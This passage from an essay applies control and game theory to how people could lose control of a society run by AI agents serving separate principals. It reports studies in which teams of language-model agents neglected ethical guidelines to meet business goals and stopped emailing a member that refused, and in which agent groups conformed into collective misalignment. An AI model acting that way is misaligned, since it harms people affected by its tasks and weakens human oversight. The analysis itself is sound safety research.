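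Publishing z removes the fixed mode. If every principal follows u = −kz, the equation becomes z' = (0.1 − k)z, and any k above 0.1 makes the gap shrink. In practice, a serious problem would usually leave some trace in people's own data before anyone published a statistic. Even a faint trace means the mode is no longer fixed, but as with the nearly canceling pipes, that doesn't make the mode easy to control.

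If only a fraction f of the principals respond, the average action is −fkz, and each responder needs a k above 0.1/f to shrink the gap. A k of 0.1 holds the gap steady when everyone responds, but when only one in a hundred does, each responder has to react a hundred times as strongly, which may be impossible. If no action can be larger than 1, the responders can't reduce a gap of more than 10f, because at full effort z' = 0.1z − f.

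This gives a simple version of the disempowerment argument if f stands for the share of influence over z, rather than the share of people. If the people who respond to z have 60% of the influence, they need a k above 0.17 and can recover from any gap below 6. If their share falls to 6%, they need a k above 1.7 and can recover only from gaps below 0.6. This can happen even if the AI systems with the other 94% obey their own principals completely.

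Published statistics also arrive late. If the responders act on the value of z from three months earlier, the gap shrinks only if their combined response, fk, is between 0.1 and about 6.2. Above that range they overcorrect, and the swings in z keep growing. Suppose every principal expects 1% to respond and chooses k = 20, which would give a combined response of 0.2. If more than 31% respond, the economy becomes unstable. Each principal's rule was reasonable given what that principal expected, so this is another failure of separate design.

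### When helping costs more than it brings

The analysis so far assumes that principals respond whenever they can. Now suppose N principals all read z perfectly and without delay, but each minimizes its own total of z² + u² over all future time. Each principal's total includes the full harm from z and its own effort, but its action changes the average by only 1/N of the action's size.

If they all follow the same rule u = −kz and none can gain by changing it alone, k is the positive solution of

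(2N − 1)k² − 0.2Nk − 1 = 0

If they chose a rule together, they would pick k = 1.105, no matter how many they are.

| Who chooses the rule | k | Time for the gap to halve |
|---|---|---|
| All principals together | 1.105 | 0.7 years |
| 10 principals separately | 0.288 | 3.7 years |
| 1,000 principals separately | 0.105 | 144 years |
| 1 million principals separately | 0.100005 | 137,000 years |

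The million principals stabilize the economy, but too slowly to make a practical difference. If they also discount future costs by 4% a year, as people might with money, each chooses a k of about 0.08 and the gap grows by 2% a year. If they chose together, the gap would still shrink rapidly.

The problem is one of incentives, and the usual remedies are taxes, subsidies and binding agreements. More or better statistics would not help, because everyone already knows z. More obedient AI systems would not help either, because a system that spent extra effort on z without its principal's approval would be disobeying. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies the same problem in language-model agents that draw on a shared energy reserve. A withdrawal can meet one agent's current demand, but withdrawals by several agents deplete the reserve and leave less for all of them later.

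The calculation also helps show where Kulveit and colleagues disagree with their critics. If human influence is mainly private property, such as shares and votes in a company, each owner benefits fully from protecting it, and an honest AI adviser may be all the owner needs. If it is more like z, a shared condition that each person can barely affect, the adviser would correctly report that acting alone isn't worthwhile. Both descriptions are partly true. A shareholder can refuse to give up a board seat, but one worker or consumer can't keep a whole labor market dependent on people.

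Competition can turn even private control into a problem of the second kind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms with strict human oversight will lose ground to firms that delegate more. Each firm's owners might then prefer to give up some oversight whatever the other firms do, even if all the owners would prefer that every firm keep it.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a general model of principals whose AI agents act for them. In a *delegation game*, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. The model has one set of payoffs for what the agents pursue and another for what the principals want. The goal is to measure how much the principals lose compared with the best average payoff they could get.

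In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a road along the beach. A car gets 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road, minus 3 if both take the motorway or 2 if both take the beach road:

| | Car 2: motorway | Car 2: beach road |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1: motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Car 1: beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The passengers can have different preferences from their cars, but suppose they want exactly what the table shows, so that each passenger has perfect control. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it without disobeying or making an error, and the average payoff is 3. If one had taken the beach road, the average would have been 4, and the passengers could have taken turns on that road.

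The model separates four ways in which such games can go wrong:

| | Between a principal and its agent | Among the agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | How similar are the agent's preferences to the principal's? | How similar are the agents' preferences to one another? |
| **Capabilities** | How close does the agent come to its best response to the others? | How much of the avoidable loss from selfish behavior do the agents avoid? |

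Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and any combination of values is possible. Sourbut and colleagues rescale the payoffs before comparing preferences, because multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten doesn't change what it prefers. In the route example, both measures of control are 1. With the scaling from the paper's experiments, the alignment between the two cars is about 0.35, and their collective capability is 0 because they end up in the selfish outcome.

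The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose on average:

loss ≤ M + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − C)(w* − w₀)] + R

M is the part due to agents whose preferences differ from their principals'. w* is the agents' best average payoff, w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium when they are perfectly capable, and w_ε is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium when they make mistakes. C is the agents' collective capability, r converts their payoffs into the principals' units, and R accounts for differences in scale between the agents' payoffs. For the two cars, M and R are zero, w₀ and w_ε are both 3, w* is 4, r is 1 and C is 0. The bound is therefore 1, which equals the passengers' loss.

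Another bound limits how far the best achievable average falls short of giving everyone their favorite outcome. Having the motorway to themselves would be worth 6 to each passenger, but they can't both have that, so they fall short by at least 2. The bound for this example is 2.8.

Sourbut and colleagues also proved that perfect control can coexist with an almost total loss. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 100 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 101. Each agent does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 instead of 100. That loss of 99 is 98% of the range of payoffs, which runs from 0 to 101.

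Nearly identical preferences don't prevent this. For example, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 1,000. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, but if the numbers differ, the agent that named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4. Yet each gains by naming a number just below the other's, and in the only equilibrium both name 2.

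Perfect scores on control and collective capability ensure a Pareto efficient outcome, but not the best total for the principals. If the first agent's payoffs are scaled ten times as large as the second's, agents that maximize the sum of their own payoffs will accept a loss of nine for the second principal in return for a gain of one for the first. Besides obeying their principals, the agents have to weigh them fairly against one another.

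To test the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and kept the others at 0.9. The principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures, and in these small games alignment mattered more than capabilities. The same relationships held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bounds became looser. Alignment can be estimated from data by comparing payoffs, but capabilities are harder to estimate because that requires knowing what the agents could have done instead.

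Delegation games model the incentive problem in the toy economy but not the missing statistic, because they have no state that changes over time and no measurements that reach only some players. Results such as Wang and Davison's cover that statistic but leave out incentives, so neither theory covers the whole social case.

### People want different things

Many of the theorems in earlier sections are about teams, so it might seem that none of them applies to people with different goals.

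Fixed modes don't depend on the controllers' goals. Wang and Davison's theorem, and Gong and Aldeen's extension of it to any kind of control law, describe what a set of controllers can do with given information. The results about prices already concern people with separate goals.

The limits on teams also apply to selfish principals, once someone has chosen how to add up everyone's costs. A team with the same information could follow any rules that selfish principals could, so selfish principals can't achieve a lower total cost than the best team. They must also lose at least as much as that team does from not sharing observations. The best rules remain hard to compute, because a method that could find them for every mix of goals would also have to work when all the goals are the same, as they are in a team.

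The guarantees for teams are less robust, because Ho and Chu's theorem and the coordinator method rely on honest reports and agreed rules.

The plant can remain stable even when the principals have different goals. Suppose half the principals in the toy economy want z to be 1 and the other half want it to be −1, and each pushes z toward its own target with strength k. The targets cancel in the average action, which is still −kz, so z settles at zero for any k above 0.1. But neither group gets what it wants, and the two keep pushing against each other forever with actions of size k.

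Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, describe how a designer can combine such preferences into one objective. They rely on a theorem from social choice theory, the study of how groups rank outcomes. The ranking has to meet three conditions:

- If everyone is better off with one outcome than with another, the ranking puts it higher.
- The order of two outcomes depends only on how people evaluate those two.
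- The ranking is continuous, so that tiny errors in people's costs don't upset it.

If there are at least three possible outcomes, the whole ranking comes from a single cost function that depends only on each person's own cost.

The theorem does not determine which cost function to use. Suppose two homes can generate 6 and 2 kilowatts of solar power, but the power line they share can carry only 4. Hall and colleagues compare three rules for such cases. Minimizing the total cutback doesn't select one split, because every split that fills the line has the same total. Minimizing the largest cutback takes 2 kilowatts from each home, so the second home supplies nothing. Proportional fairness, which maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the homes' outputs, lets each home supply 2.

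Choosing among these rules is a political decision. The method also assumes a planner with authority over the system, and part of the dispute is whether anyone would have that authority over a society full of AI systems. The method can help people agree on what they want, but it doesn't give them the means to achieve it.

### AI systems can talk to one another cheaply

Many of the earlier difficulties arise because controllers can't communicate. AI systems could exchange more data in a second than the managers of a supply chain exchange in a year. If they shared all their data immediately and without errors, and followed one jointly chosen set of rules, the obstacles in Witsenhausen's problem and the tiger problem would disappear.

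Communication can only pass on measurements that someone has taken. Rotkowitz and Lall's test requires messages to travel at least as fast as disturbances, so the speed of communication matters only relative to the speed of events. AI systems that trade, hire and build faster than people speed up both communication and events.

The results about message size also apply. A modern network could send the bits that Nisan and Segal's bound requires for 30 licenses within seconds. For 60 licenses, the bound exceeds 10¹⁷ bits, or about 15,000 terabytes. In practice, people can accept a simpler allocation or hope that the worst case is rare.

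Honest agents that talk constantly can still produce poor results. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of language-model agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting projects based on conduct that US regulators had penalized. In the other two, the agents built a news recommender and a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

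On average, the teams met the business goals better but followed their developer's published guidelines less closely. In the main comparison, with Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers left out every refusal. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Agents with a narrow part of the task also tended to overlook ethical limits on the whole task.

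All the agents in a team worked for one client, so the study doesn't directly test separate principals. But it is good evidence that a group can be misaligned even if its members are aligned, since a shared goal and email were not enough to align the teams.

Communication can itself cause problems. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that, across nine language models, agents were influenced by both their own leanings and the majority, and that groups of individually aligned agents could settle into a stable misaligned state. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents with fixed roles took their turns could produce large swings in the outcome. In control theory terms, the order of turns is part of the information structure, because it determines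 whose words each agent has seen before it answers.

Communication alone may not solve the incentive problem. Ruan and Zhang cite experiments by Elinor Ostrom in which people shared a limited resource. Participants achieved 37% of the possible benefit without communication, and 97 to 100% with repeated communication and penalties they had chosen themselves. When Dante repeated the experiment with language-model agents in 2025, the agents achieved 100% with agreements and penalties but failed when they could only communicate. A more capable or differently trained model might do better with communication alone, but a principal who gains from breaking a promise could still instruct an obedient agent to break it.

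### People can change the institutions

People can change an information structure. The toy economy became controllable as soon as the office published its statistic, and real governments meter and tax pollution and require companies to publish accounts. A fixed mode is fixed only for a particular information structure, so the theorem can help identify what needs to change.

*Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. One agent writes a document, a second checks its facts against the sources, and a third judges the argument without access to the sources, which are withheld by design. Access controls enforce this division, so the system doesn't rely on the agents to respect it. The paper reports on 474 completed projects and argues that such structures can make a group reliable even if its members aren't. However, a single designer set up all three roles, and separate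 principals can't assume that their systems will share a designer.

Ruan and Zhang want agents with different owners to build their own institutions. Their design adds a public record and a way to reward or penalize each owner, both of which the toy economy lacked. If the rewards reflected what each action was worth to everyone, owners would have reason to choose k = 1.105. But making each agent accountable to its own owner would not be enough. The million principals in the table fully controlled their agents and still did almost nothing. The system also has to record the harmful action, and much of what matters to people will never be recorded on a blockchain.

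Reform is also a collective decision. Someone has to notice that z matters, enough people have to want a change, and each of them gains only a little from working for it. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that benefit from the old rules to use their growing wealth to defend them. People have often passed laws against powerful interests, so reform is possible, but we can't assume it will succeed when the question is whether people remain in control.

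The timing of a reform also matters. Suppose z starts at 1, nobody responds until the reform takes effect, and no action can be larger than 1. If everyone responds afterward, the reform has to take effect within 23 years, before z reaches 10. If half respond, the limit is 16 years. If only a tenth respond, it is already too late at the start. The theorems about fixed information structures still apply within each period before and after a reform, but they don't determine whether the reform will happen in time.

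### Nobody has the equations

Engineers who design aircraft controllers have a model of how aircraft move, but nobody has a comparable model of society. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, nevertheless argues that AI alignment research should make much more use of formal control theory. Perrier answers the objection that modern AI is too complex for control theory by pointing out that the theory has methods for uncertain models and random disturbances. Approximate models can still give useful safety limits, and practical controllers often plan only a short way ahead and then revise the plan.

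Perrier also models separate AI systems as players, each with its own objective, whose states depend on one another's actions. Perrier acknowledges that the equations for an equilibrium may be very hard to solve. For a whole economy, writing down the right equations would be harder than solving them.

Watson and Brezovec raise a more radical objection, that outsiders can only disturb a social system and never control it. Chin and colleagues respond that someone who understands how a system reacts, and can intervene to reliably produce the desired results, has a meaningful degree of control.

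The lack of a model matters more for some theorems than for others. If no information about z reaches anyone who can act on it, no rule can respond to z, whether or not anybody knows the equations. Recognizing such a missing path requires knowing only who can observe what and whose actions have which effects. But finding an exact cancellation requires precise numbers, and the cancellation would not last long in a changing society.

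The positive results depend much more on a model, because someone has to know the plant to work out the controllers. Langbort and Delvenne's separate designers are closer to people who direct separate AI systems, but their factor of two applies to a specific kind of plant with a shared cost function, so it can't be used as an estimate for society.

Simple feedback can work with little knowledge. If the principals in the toy economy know only that z grows at no more than 0.2 a year, they can all choose k = 0.3 and be safe. But they need to know which direction to push. If 30% of them push equally hard in the wrong direction, the average response falls to 0.4k, and k has to be above 0.25. If half of them do, no k is large enough.
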